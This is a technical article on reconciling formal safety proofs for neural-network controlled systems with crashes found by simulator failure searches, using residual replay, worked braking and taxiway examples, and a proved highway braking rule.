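# Model mismatch between formal safety proofs and failure searches in high-fidelity simulators

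## What a safety proof and a simulated failure each claim

Model mismatch is the difference between a mathematical model of a system and the thing the model stands for, which may be a physical machine or a more detailed simulation of one. It causes particular trouble for machines whose controller is a trained neural network. Engineers check such machines in two ways. They prove that a simplified model of the machine never enters a dangerous state, and they search runs of a detailed simulator for one that ends in a crash. Sometimes the same controller has both a valid proof and a recorded crash in the simulator. Whether the two results contradict each other depends on how the simplified model relates to the simulator, and writing out both results in full gives an exact answer.

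### The closed loop

Safety proofs and failure searches both study a closed loop. A controller sends commands to a physical system (the plant), sensors measure what the plant does, and the controller uses those measurements to choose the next command. The loop operates in an environment that includes wind, other vehicles, pedestrians and light. Safety is a property of the whole loop. A neural network controller can output a reasonable command for each separate input and still steer an aircraft off a taxiway over twenty steps, because every small error changes the next input.

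In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) study ACAS Xu, a real collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the controller receives the relative position, heading and speed of an approaching aircraft and picks one of five commands: fly straight, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The original design looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes. A set of 45 small neural networks does the same job in about 3 megabytes, but nobody had proved that they prevent a collision from every starting position.

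To attempt a safety proof, Clavière and colleagues used a model with five state variables. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and the intruder never turns. The controller reads the exact state, and the aircraft starts turning as soon as it receives a new command, which they admit is not quite realistic. A model like this, about which someone proves a safety theorem, is the verified model. A flight simulator with sensor noise, climbing intruders and slow responses to turn commands would be a detailed simulator of the same situation, though it would still have its own errors.

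### Reachability analysis

The reachable set of a model at a given time is the set of all states the model can be in, over every allowed starting state and every allowed disturbance. The model is safe if this set never includes an unsafe state. For nonlinear plants, no algorithm can decide in every case whether this holds, so tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the over-approximation includes no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set.

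Clavière and colleagues build their safety proof step by step. They cover all the starting states with boxes (one interval per state variable) and pair each box with the command in force at the start. For each box, a numerical method with guaranteed error bounds encloses every state the two aircraft can pass through during the next second, then computes a tighter enclosure of the states they can be in at the end of that second. A different method finds every command the neural network could issue for any state in the box. If the network could issue both "left" and "straight on", the analysis follows both. Clavière and colleagues prove by induction that after twenty steps the boxes together contain every state the model can reach in twenty seconds.

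This works only for models small enough to enclose. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on 12 standard benchmark problems whose models have between 2 and 12 state variables. Their own tool handled ten of the problems and the runner-up eight. No tool handled the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking problem with only 4, so having few state variables doesn't guarantee success. Akinwande and colleagues had also further simplified the models by replacing continuous motion with fixed time steps, which they note changes how the closed loop behaves.

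A detailed simulator poses a problem for reachability tools beyond its size. These tools need equations, or something equivalent, that they can enclose, but a simulator that renders camera images returns only the next state when queried. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, judged closed-loop proof intractable for this kind of system, in which the network takes images as input and operates in a complex environment.

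### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

Falsification is a search for a simulated run that violates a safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the target of this search as a sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification. Such a sequence is called a counterexample. The search can treat the simulator as a black box, feeding in disturbances and using a measure of danger in the outcome, such as how close two vehicles came to each other, to decide what to try next.

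Since the search only ever runs the simulator, the simulator can contain almost anything. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system then under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. They received the software as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden. For a search this was no obstacle. They steered the simulation by choosing the seeds of its random number generator, and could reproduce any failure by running the same seeds again. (Those seeds mean nothing in another program, so anyone who wants to compare the failure with a proof also needs the recorded states.)

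Finding some failure is often too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no controller will save its passengers. Adaptive stress testing (AST), the method of Lee and colleagues, therefore looks for the most likely failure. Let $s_t$ be the simulator's state at step $t$, $d_t$ the disturbance at that step, and $p(d_t \mid s_t)$ its probability density under a disturbance model that the testers supply. AST seeks the disturbances that maximise

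$$\prod_{t} p(d_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

It hands this problem to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent plays the environment, and its reward is

$$R(s_t,d_t)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure}\\ -m & \text{if the run has ended without one}\\ \log p(d_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

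where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $m$ is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run stayed from failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product above, so among failing runs the most likely one earns the most. If the bonus lies far enough above $-m$, the agent does best to cause a failure first and make it more likely afterwards. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a harsher version: zero for a failure, minus infinity for a run that ends without one, and the same log-probabilities in between.

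Julian and colleagues applied AST to a small aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A neural network steered using pictures that a wing camera took once a second. The search needed the simulator only to load a state, advance one step, and report whether the run was over and whether it had failed. In 400 ordinary test runs, the controller had brought the aircraft to within about a metre of the centre line after 20 seconds. AST then altered the images, changing each pixel by no more than $\delta$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With two possible disturbances per step and $\delta = 0.027$, it found no failure. With $\delta = 0.028$, it drove the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centre line in 26 steps, at a log-likelihood of about −126. With $\delta = 0.040$, it needed only 11 steps, and the log-likelihood rose to about −98. The larger pixel changes produced the more likely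 failure because the search needed fewer of them. These likelihoods depend on the bell curve that Julian and colleagues chose for the size of the disturbance, and a different curve could reorder the failures.

### The two claims written out

Call the verified model $M$ and the detailed simulator $S$. With $\pi$ for the controller, $h$ for the sensor model and $f$ for the plant model, $M$ is

$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k, \pi(h(x_k))\big) + w_k, \qquad x_0 \in X_0,\quad w_k \in W.$$

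Here $X_0$ is the set of allowed starting states and $W$ is the disturbance set, a bounded set from which $M$ may draw an unknown error at each step. Let $A$ be the unsafe states and $T$ the number of steps that the proof covers. The proof establishes

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall w_0,\dots,w_{T-1} \in W,\ \forall k \le T:\quad x_k \notin A.$$

The simulator has its own state $s$, usually with many more variables, and moves by $s_{k+1} = F(s_k, d_k)$, where $F$ includes the same controller. A projection $P$ picks out of $s$ the few variables that $M$ has (and, if the simulator runs at a finer time step, one looks only at the instants that $M$ has too). The recorded crash establishes

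$$\exists s_0,\ \exists d_0, d_1, \dots,\ \exists k \le T:\quad P(s_k) \in A.$$

The two statements can both be true because they are about different systems, $M$ and $S$. If $M$ and $S$ were the same system, the statements would contradict each other. Hartung, Hess and colleagues (2017) write in *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* that proofs hold "only relative to the model that was used".

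The proof would apply to the simulator if behaviour inclusion held, meaning that every run of $S$, after projection, is also a run of $M$.

1. Take any run $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ of $S$. By inclusion, $P(s_0), P(s_1), \dots, P(s_T)$ is a run of $M$.
2. By the safety theorem, no run of $M$ enters $A$ within $T$ steps.
3. So $P(s_k) \notin A$ for every $k \le T$, and the run of $S$ is safe.

The idea is old. Hartung and colleagues call it trace conformance and note that others use language inclusion, refinement and implementation relation, among other terms, for basically the same thing. They distinguish relating two models, where inclusion can be formally proved, from relating a model to a physical system, which can be known only through measurements. Reachset conformance, a weaker condition, is enough for safety alone. It compares the reachable sets at each moment, regardless of which run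 reached which state. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) use it in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* to transfer safety properties from a model to the finished product.

If the proof is correct and the crash happened in the simulator, then the crashing run, once projected, cannot be a run of $M$. Either it began outside $X_0$, or at some step up to the crash the simulator moved in a way that no disturbance in $W$ can explain. The residual is the difference between the simulator's step and the step $M$ predicts without disturbance. Checking the residuals against $W$ shows which steps $M$ does not allow.

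In an invented example, an aircraft rolls along a taxiway, and each second its controller halves its sideways offset $x$ from the centre line. The verified model is $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ is an unknown error of at most 0.1 metres per step. The aircraft starts within 1 metre of the centre line, and any offset beyond 1.2 metres is unsafe. In the model, the offset is at most 0.6 metres from the first step onward, so the model is safe for all time. In the simulator, however, a steady crosswind pushes the aircraft 0.7 metres further out each second. From a start at 1 metre, the offset grows to 1.2 metres and then to 1.3, which is unsafe. Both results are correct, because the proof allows for an error of only 0.1 metres per step and the residual in the simulator is 0.7.

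The safety proof covers every error in the disturbance set $W$, however improbable, but excludes errors even slightly outside it. The disturbance model in AST need not have a boundary, and a normal distribution has none. A search can therefore find a plausible failure whose disturbances the proof excluded.

The argument assumes that both results concern the same controller, unsafe states and stretch of time, so these need to be checked before the residuals. They can easily differ. Clavière and colleagues count any approach closer than 500 feet horizontally as a collision. Corso and colleagues give an example specification that forbids two aircraft to be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. An intruder that passes 400 feet to the side and 300 feet above is therefore a collision under the first definition but is allowed by the second. The time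 covered can also differ, and a proof that covers 20 seconds does not establish what happens in second 25.

### Over-approximation is a separate gap

Over-approximation in a sound reachability tool cannot hide a failure of $M$, so it cannot explain a clash between proof and simulation. Let $R_k$ be the set of states $M$ can reach at step $k$, and let $\hat R_k$ be the larger set that the tool computes, so that $R_k \subseteq \hat R_k$. If $M$ could fail at step $k$, some unsafe state would lie in $R_k$ and hence in $\hat R_k$. The tool would then find that $\hat R_k$ overlaps the unsafe set $A$ and withhold its certificate.

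Over-approximation can, however, prevent a tool from proving that a safe model is safe. The computed set may overlap $A$ only in states that $M$ never reaches, so the tool of Akinwande and colleagues reports an overlap as "inconclusive", never "unsafe". In the taxiway example, a crude tool that pads its bound by 0.8 metres per step would get a bound of 1.4 metres after one step and fail to prove a safe model safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early attempts to join neural networks to existing reachability programs often had large over-approximation errors. Boxes are a common cause. When the true reachable set rotates, as it does for a turning vehicle, a box with fixed axes has to grow to keep it covered, and the excess builds up from step to step. Clavière and colleagues reduce the excess by dividing each control period into several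 shorter integration steps.

More computing time and better set shapes shrink this gap, but they don't reduce model mismatch, because even the exact reachable set of $M$ omits any behaviour that $M$ omits. Metzger, Schmitt and Schwenger warn in *Conservative Hybrid Automata from Development Artifacts* that behaviour missing from the model can lead to "formally verified, but unsafe systems". A tool with loose bounds offers little protection against mismatch either. If the taxiway tool padded its bound by 0.3 metres per step, the bound after one step would be 0.9 metres and the tool would still certify the model, but the aircraft in the simulator would still be at 1.2 metres.

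All of this depends on the tool being sound. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu because it computed the reachable states only at separate instants, so it could miss a collision between them. When a method misses a failure that occurs in its own model, a simulated crash may expose an error in the proof.

### Four pairs of results

*Proof and failure.* If the proof is sound and its setup matches the simulation's, the crash shows that $M$ does not contain all of $S$'s behaviour. The theorem about $M$ still holds, but applying it to $S$ is no longer justified. The crash does not establish that the real machine would crash, because the simulator may be inaccurate. Koren and colleagues use the term spurious failure for a crash that occurs only because a simulator is inaccurate. They are referring to crude simulators, but detailed ones have defects too. Prebet, Teuber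 and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a rule for highway driving safe and then found that the simulator supplied with the case did not match its written specification.

*Proof and no failure found.* Here $M$ is safe, and a search of $S$ has found no failure. Corso and colleagues note that confidence grows with more sampling, but that ruling out every failure of a black box may take an impossibly large number of samples. A small change in the search's limits can also change the result. In the taxiing results of Julian and colleagues, there was no failure at a pixel limit of 0.027 but there was one at 0.028. A search that finds no failure is at best weak evidence that the proof carries over to the simulator, because a simulated run can depart from the behaviour of $M$ at its third step and still end safely, and a search that reports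 only crashes will never flag it.

When the search finds a failure and the tools find no proof, the simulator is unsafe and the status of $M$ is open. If the crashing run, after projection, is also a run of $M$, then $M$ is unsafe too. No tool can prove it safe, and effort should go into the controller. If the projected run is not a run of $M$, a tighter analysis may still prove $M$ safe, but the simulator would remain unsafe. For their benchmarks, Akinwande and colleagues sampled runs of the same models that the tools analyse. In that case the projection changes nothing, and a single run that reaches the unsafe states refutes the safety claim.

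With neither a proof nor a failure, nothing follows about either system beyond what the sampling supports. This is the case for the quadrotor and the spacecraft docking problem. None of the six tools certified them, and Akinwande and colleagues do not list them among the specifications that fail. They may well be safe. A tighter tool could settle whether the models are safe, but not whether the models include what a detailed quadrotor simulator includes.

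## Replaying a simulator failure in the verified model

Replay searches a crashing run of $S$ for the step at which it departs from $M$. At each recorded step, it checks whether some disturbance in $W$ would have taken $M$ from the same state to the same next state. The time of the departure and the quantity that differs are usually enough to identify the broken assumption.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and is 45 metres from a stationary obstacle when its controller brakes. In the verified model the brakes deliver 5 m/s², with an unknown error of at most 0.5 m/s² that can change over time. In the worst case the car brakes at 4.5 m/s² throughout and stops after $20^2/(2\times 4.5) = 44.4$ metres, so the model is safe by a margin of 0.56 metres.

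In the simulator, the brakes overheat. They decelerate the car at 5 m/s² for the first two seconds, but at only 3 m/s² after that. In those two seconds the car covers 30 metres and slows to 10 m/s. It needs another $10^2/(2\times 3) = 16.7$ metres to stop, or 46.7 in all, but the obstacle is only 15 metres away. The car hits it 4.3 seconds after braking begins, at $\sqrt{10^2 - 2\times 3\times 15} \approx 3.2$ m/s.

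### Matching the two setups

A difference in setup can look exactly like an error in the model, so the setups come first. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, start the two systems they compare from the same initial conditions and feed them the same inputs, so that any remaining difference comes from the systems themselves. With a margin of 0.56 metres, small discrepancies are enough to turn a safe stop into a crash. There are seven things to compare:

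- Initial state. The projected start must lie in $X_0$. If the theorem covers speeds up to 20 m/s and the simulated car starts at 20.2, its worst stopping distance is 45.3 metres, and it can crash with brakes that meet the specification.
- Horizon. The failure must happen within the time that the proof covers. A proof for the first 4 seconds would not conflict with this crash, because at 4 seconds the car is still a metre short of the obstacle.
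- Safety requirement. Both sides must use the same unsafe set and measure distance between the same points on the vehicles.
- Units. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, a deceleration error of 2 m/s² changes the speed by only 0.2 m/s. Anyone who compares that 0.2 with the bound of 0.5 m/s² will miss a violation.
- Control period and delay. At 20 m/s the car uses up its whole margin in 0.03 seconds, so a slightly later first response to the brake command is enough for a crash.
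- Meaning of each action. In the highway simulator that Prebet and colleagues used, the default "brake" action lowered a target speed by one notch, which could make a slow car accelerate.
- Behaviour of other agents. The proof assumes an obstacle that stands still. If the simulated obstacle creeps towards the car at 0.2 m/s, it covers 0.9 metres before the worst-case car has stopped.

If a simulator setting is adjustable, the quickest test is to match it to $M$ and rerun the failure. If the crash disappears, the setting was responsible.

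The replay also needs a complete enough record of the failure. For a robot that presses its tool against a surface, Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, say a test case must contain the initial state, the initial mode (in contact or not), the inputs, the measured outputs and a timestamp for each measurement. If a failure search saved only its random seeds, someone has to rerun the simulator with logging on.

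### Projecting the trace and computing residuals

The simulator's state may include brake temperature, tyre slip and the pitch of the car's body. The projection $P$ keeps only the distance covered, $p$, and the speed, $v$, at the instants that $M$ has. Let $M$ advance in steps of half a second, with a braking error $e_k$ that stays constant during each step. While the car is moving,

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - 0.5\,(5 - e_k), \qquad p_{k+1} = p_k + 0.5\,v_k - 0.125\,(5 - e_k), \qquad |e_k| \le 0.5.$$

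A positive $e_k$ means weaker braking. The disturbance set $W$ consists of the pairs $(0.125\,e,\ 0.5\,e)$ with $|e| \le 0.5$, where the first number is an extra distance in metres and the second an extra speed in metres per second. The residual of step $k$ is

$$w_k = P(s_{k+1}) - f\big(P(s_k), u_k\big),$$

where $u_k$ is the command that the controller issued in the simulator, here "brake at 5 m/s²". Around the moment when the brakes fade, the numbers are as follows.

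| Step begins at | Speed then | Speed 0.5 s later, simulator | Speed 0.5 s later, $M$ without disturbance | Residual (distance, speed) | Braking error $e_k$ that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 15.0 m/s | 12.5 m/s | 12.5 m/s | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 12.5 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 10.0 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 7.5 m/s | (0.25, 1.0) | 2.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 8.5 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 6.0 m/s | (0.25, 1.0) | 2.0 m/s² |

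Each prediction starts from the simulator's latest state, because comparing the simulation with a single run of $M$ from the beginning would mix old and new errors. After 4 seconds, the undisturbed car in $M$ is standing at 40 metres and the simulated car is at 44. An error of 0.5 m/s² sustained from the start, which $M$ allows, would produce the same gap, so the gap cannot be used to tell whether or when the error exceeded what $M$ allows.

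The choice of $u_k$ matters just as much. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) distinguishes the command a controller chooses from the effect that reaches the plant, which can differ because of wheel slip, for example. The residual must be computed from the command. If someone instead uses the deceleration that the simulated brakes achieved, 3 m/s², every residual becomes zero and the analysis misses the brake fade.

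The verified model also contains the controller, so the replay has to check that the controller in $M$ could have issued $u_k$ at $P(s_k)$. Suppose the simulated sensor overestimates the distance and the controller brakes late. All the plant residuals may still lie in $W$, because the car responded to every command as the model allows. The mismatch is instead in the late braking command, which fails the controller check because the sensor broke the model's assumption about it.

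Some verified models have no single disturbance added at the end of a step. Mitsch and Platzer work with models that combine differential equations and free choices, and they replace the residual with a check of whether the model can get from one measurement to the next. In one example, a quantity $x$ changes at the rate $x^2 + x$ for an unspecified time. Starting from 2, $x$ can reach 3 but cannot fall to any lower value. Models with sudden events need separate bounds for those events. Tang and Althoff use one set for disturbances during continuous motion, another for measurement errors, and a third for the error in the robot's state just after it touches or leaves the surface. A replay has to compare a jump at contact with the third set.

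### Why single steps are enough

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that if a model can reproduce each recorded step from the state recorded at the start of that step, it can also reproduce the whole record. The state summarises everything about the past that affects the future, so once $M$ reaches a recorded state, it can continue from there with the next disturbance, which joins the steps into one run.

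This argument requires that the record contain every state variable of $M$ and that $M$ be free to choose a new disturbance at each step. The second condition fails when the proof treats an unknown as constant. The general model form in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling*, by Lützow and colleagues, includes disturbances that change from step to step and parameters that stay constant throughout a run. If the braking error were such a parameter, a car that brakes at 4.6 m/s² for one second and at 5.4 m/s² for the next would satisfy the bound at every step but match no run of the model. The replay would need a single value that fits every step.

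A residual that exceeds its bound by less than the log's rounding error is not evidence of a mismatch, so the check needs a tolerance. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff accept a match to within $10^{-6}$ when they test whether a nonlinear model reproduces a record. In the braking case, the required error is four times the bound, so the tolerance makes no difference.

### The first step outside the disturbance set

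The first violation in the braking run is the step that begins at 2.0 seconds. Until then, the simulated car follows a run of $M$, and from then on the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The proof is still valid, but it does not cover a car whose brakes fade like this.

The first violation can occur before the crash becomes unavoidable. $M$ is safe from any state in which the car can still stop in time by braking at 4.5 m/s², which requires the remaining gap to exceed $v^2/9$. At 3.5 seconds the simulated car has 3.375 metres left and needs 3.361, so it would have stopped at least 1.4 centimetres short of the obstacle if the brakes had returned to within their specification at that moment. At 4.0 seconds it has 1.0 metre left and needs 1.8. The car therefore leaves the provably safe region between 3.5 and 4.0 seconds, although the bound breaks at 2.0. The violation at 2.0 seconds shows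 which assumption failed, and the later exit from the safe region indicates how long the failure had to last to do harm.

Many proofs already contain the second test. Mitsch and Platzer base theirs on an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out unsafe states and remains true after every step the model allows. A run that crashes must therefore break the invariant, and the step that first breaks it must be one the model does not allow. The residual of that step is a useful cross-check on the whole replay.

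### Five explanations for the clash

A start outside $X_0$ is the easiest explanation to confirm. The theorem of Prebet and colleagues excludes starts from which a crash is already unavoidable, because no controller could satisfy it there. A failure search without this exclusion can place the car 10 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and report a crash, which is not evidence against the controller. If a good controller could have avoided the crash from a start outside $X_0$, the theorem covers too few starts.

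If the start is allowed and a residual lies outside $W$, the simulator has broken a disturbance bound. The next step is to check which of the simulator's other variables changed at that moment. In the braking run, that would be the brake temperature. This traces the mismatch to a physical effect that $M$ omits, but only measurements of real brakes can show whether they fade that much after two seconds, and the choice of repair depends on the answer.

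Sometimes a bound breaks because one of the equations in $M$ includes no uncertainty. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give the example of a pendulum whose next angle is the current angle plus the time step times the current angular velocity. If the model adds uncertainty only to the velocity and the measurement, no disturbance can explain a recorded angle that departs even slightly from this formula. Such a violation may be unrelated to the cause of the crash, and it often appears from the first step on, long before anything dangerous happens.

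When the safety requirements differ, by contrast, every residual can pass. Suppose the simulator reports a collision whenever the gap falls below 1 metre, while the theorem forbids only contact. A car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² throughout stops with 0.56 metres to spare. The simulator records a failure, but the run is a run of $M$ and the theorem is still true. Anyone who had not compared the two requirements would wrongly blame the proof.

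A numerical artefact is a failure caused by the simulator's approximate arithmetic. The simplest test is to repeat the run with a smaller integration step and see whether the crash remains. Timing errors also show up in the residuals. If the simulated brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, the speed residual in the first step implies a braking error of 1.0 m/s² and the distance residual implies 1.8 m/s². No constant error fits both, which suggests that something changed within the step.

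When the setups match, the start is in $X_0$, the controller's commands agree, every residual lies in $W$, and the crash still occurs with a finer integration step, the remaining explanation is an error in the proof or in the tool that produced it. Suppose the obstacle is moved to 42 metres and a tool still certifies the model as safe. In the simulator, the brakes deliver a steady 4.6 m/s², so the car needs 43.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 3.7 m/s. Every residual corresponds to a braking error of 0.4 m/s², which is within the bound of 0.5. The crashing run is therefore a run of $M$, and the theorem is false. A hand calculation confirms this, since the worst-case stopping distance in the model is 44.4 metres. The tool may have applied the error with the wrong sign, taking 5.5 m/s² as the weakest braking and computing a stopping distance of 36.4 metres.

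This refutation holds whether or not the simulator is realistic, because $M$ reproduces the crash by itself when given the residuals as disturbances. The residuals also help locate the bug. One can rerun the tool with only the recorded start as its initial set and only the recorded residuals as its disturbances. A sound tool must compute sets that contain the recorded state at every step, so the search for the bug can start at the first step where the state falls outside the computed set. A tool with the sign error above would exclude the car's true position after the first half second.

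### When the record is noisy or incomplete

Residuals require the full state of $M$ at every step. A record may hold only sensor readings, or $M$ may have a variable that the simulator lacks. As Mitsch and Platzer point out, the variables that determine whether a model is accurate may be the very ones that nobody can measure, and one then has to infer them from how other variables change over time. Let $y_k$ be the recorded output and $N$ the set of allowed measurement errors. The question becomes whether there exist a start $x_0 \in X_0$, disturbances $w_k \in W$ and measurement errors $n_k \in N$ such that, for every step in the record,

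$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + w_k, \qquad y_k = h(x_k) + n_k.$$

This is a feasibility problem, where the goal is to determine whether any values satisfy all the conditions at once. The steps cannot be solved separately because the disturbance in step 0 affects every later reading.

How hard it is to check whether the model can produce the record depends on the model. When the equations are linear and the sets of allowed values are boxes or similar shapes, the check is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat models that switch between several linear laws, where the active law is not observed. They add integer variables for the active law, which makes the check a mixed-integer linear program. If the program has no solution, no allowed combination of states, noise, parameter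 errors and switches produces the record, so the model is invalid for that record. They call this procedure model invalidation.

For nonlinear models, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff use a local search for disturbances that explain each record. The search can miss a solution, so its failure doesn't prove that the record lies outside the model. They therefore treat the share of records it can explain as a lower bound.

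Noise can hide a large violation. Suppose the record of the original crash contains only the distance covered, but the starting speed is known and the brake command is 5 m/s² throughout. If the readings are exact, each one determines the braking error of the step before it, and the error of 2.0 m/s² appears as it did in the table. Now suppose each reading may be wrong by up to 0.9 metres. A car that brakes at 4.94 m/s² for half a second and at 4.5 m/s² from then on stays within 0.83 metres of every recorded position up to 4 seconds. $M$ allows such a car, so the readings are now consistent with the model, even though the actual braking error was four times its bound.

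A solution to the feasibility problem therefore shows only that some run of $M$ fits the readings. That run may be safe, so the solution does not show that the proof is wrong. To test the theorem, one must also require the run to enter the unsafe set $A$. A solution would then be a counterexample, and if there is none, the crash is not a run of $M$. Adding the readings one at a time, without the crash condition, shows when they first become inconsistent with $M$. The simulator run departed from $M$ at that time or earlier.

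A longer record can help, but only if the fault eventually produces readings that the healthy model cannot produce. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault $T$-detectable if no record of length $T$ is compatible with both the healthy and the faulty model. With errors of 0.9 metres, this kind of brake fade is not detectable from the first 4 seconds of distance readings.

When a failure occurs in a simulator, it is usually better to log the true state, since the simulator has to compute it anyway. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff note that state measurements are available when the target system is a high-fidelity model. The feasibility version is needed for records from physical machines and for components whose internal state nobody can read, such as the third-party parts that Abbas and colleagues mention.

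### Why staying inside the reachable sets proves less

Reachability tools output a set of states for each time step. Checking only that each recorded state lies in the set for its time is a weaker test than checking that the record is a run of $M$. Each set contains states from many runs, so a record can pass the weaker test even if no single run contains all its states.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff illustrate this with a pendulum at rest. A single disturbance pushes its angle to either $a$ or $-a$ in the first step, and the angle stays there in the second. The reachable set is therefore $\{-a, a\}$ after each step. The record "$a$, then $-a$" lies inside the reachable set at both steps, but the model cannot produce it.

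The recorded distances in the braking crash show how much the shortcut can miss. After 2.5 seconds, a car in $M$ can have covered between 32.8 and 35.9 metres, and the simulated car has covered 34.6. After 3.5 seconds the range is 36.3 to 42.4 metres, and the simulated car has covered 41.6. After 4 seconds the simulated car has covered 44.0 metres, the most that is possible in $M$. $M$ can reach each distance recorded up to that point, although the brakes broke their bound two seconds earlier. But the only run of $M$ that reaches 44 metres after 4 seconds brakes weakly from the start and has already covered 31 metres after 2 seconds, when the simulated car had covered 30.

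If the check includes speed, it detects the mismatch sooner, but still later than the residual test. At 3 seconds the simulated car is moving at 7.0 m/s, and no run of $M$ is faster than 6.5 m/s. The residual test had already flagged the step ending at 2.5 seconds. If the shortcut uses the same sets as the proof, it will always detect the crash, because the proof shows that those sets do not intersect $A$, but it may not detect anything earlier.

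Looser reachable sets make the check even weaker. Harirchi and Ozay observe that comparing outputs with over-approximated reachable sets avoids false alarms but misses some faults. If the sets come from a looser tool than the one that produced the certificate, they may overlap $A$, and even the crash can pass the check. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) therefore allows safety properties to transfer only if the verification algorithm over-approximates at least as much as the one that checks the data.

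Experiments by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff suggest that the difference is common in practice. They simulated a pendulum 5% longer than the one in their model and used 200 recorded runs of ten steps to choose the size of the model's disturbances. When they required only that the reachable sets contain the recorded runs, the model enclosed 99% of new runs at every step but could reproduce none of them. When they required the model to reproduce the recorded runs, it also reproduced 98% of new ones, with reachable sets of nearly the same size.

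The stricter requirement was also faster to compute. It makes all the time steps share one history of disturbances, so a ten-step run of the pendulum needs only 32 auxiliary unknowns. The weaker version allows a different history at each step and needs 185. With 100 runs of 50 steps, the stricter version took 1.4 seconds to solve and the weaker one about 15.

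## A proved braking rule and crashes in a highway simulator

Prebet and colleagues proved that a car following a certain braking rule never hits the car in front. They then found simulated runs in which a car braked as the rule requires and still crashed. They could trace these crashes to a cause because they had the simulator's code and the written specification.

The ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods challenged participants to prevent a car on a highway from hitting nearby vehicles. The organisers supplied a specification, an open-source simulator called highway-env, and neural networks they had trained in it. Prebet and colleagues worked on the single-lane version.

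### The safe distance

The verified model contains two cars. The controlled car observes the road at least once every $\tau$ seconds, not necessarily at regular intervals. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, within physical limits. Prebet and colleagues wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, and carried out the proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

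The braking rule compares the places where the two cars would stop. Let $x_c$ and $v_c$ be the position and speed of the controlled car, $x_f$ and $v_f$ those of the car in front, and $L$ the length of a car. The front car may brake as hard as $B$. The controlled car can rely only on a weaker deceleration $b \le B$, because its brakes may not always deliver full power. If both cars brake now, they stop without touching provided that they are at least $L$ apart already and

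$$x_c + \frac{v_c^2}{2b} + L \;<\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

Checking the gap now and at the end is enough. Since the front car brakes at least as hard as the controlled car, the gap may grow and then shrink, but never falls below the smaller of those two values. If the front car brakes more gently than $B$, it only leaves more room.

Any action other than braking needs more room, because $\tau$ seconds may pass before the next decision. The rule permits an acceleration $a$ if the car could still stop in time by braking afterwards:

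$$x_c + \frac{v_c^2}{2b} + \Big(1+\frac{a}{b}\Big)\Big(v_c\,\tau + \frac{a\,\tau^2}{2}\Big) + L \;<\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

The added term is the distance covered in $\tau$ seconds plus the change in stopping distance that results from the new speed. (The rule has a separate case for a car that would come to rest within those $\tau$ seconds.)

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $b = 4.5$ m/s², $B = 5$ m/s² and $\tau = 1$ second. The controlled car can still brake safely if the gap between the bumpers exceeds 4.4 metres. It may coast if the gap exceeds 24.4 metres, and accelerate at 5 m/s² if the gap exceeds 51.9 metres.

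The specification suggests a standard formula from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety framework. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, applies it to the same case study. The formula assumes full acceleration during the reaction time, whatever the car does, so in this example it always requires a gap of 51.9 metres. At 30 metres, the proved rule lets the car coast, while a controller that enforces the standard distance would already brake.

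The theorem guarantees that the controlled car never hits the front car if it starts in any state that satisfies the braking condition and takes only permitted actions. Each permitted action leaves the braking condition true at the next decision, so the result follows by induction. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, whereas the collision avoidance proof of Clavière and colleagues covers twenty seconds. The theorem also covers all values of $b$, $B$, $\tau$ and $L$ with a single proof.

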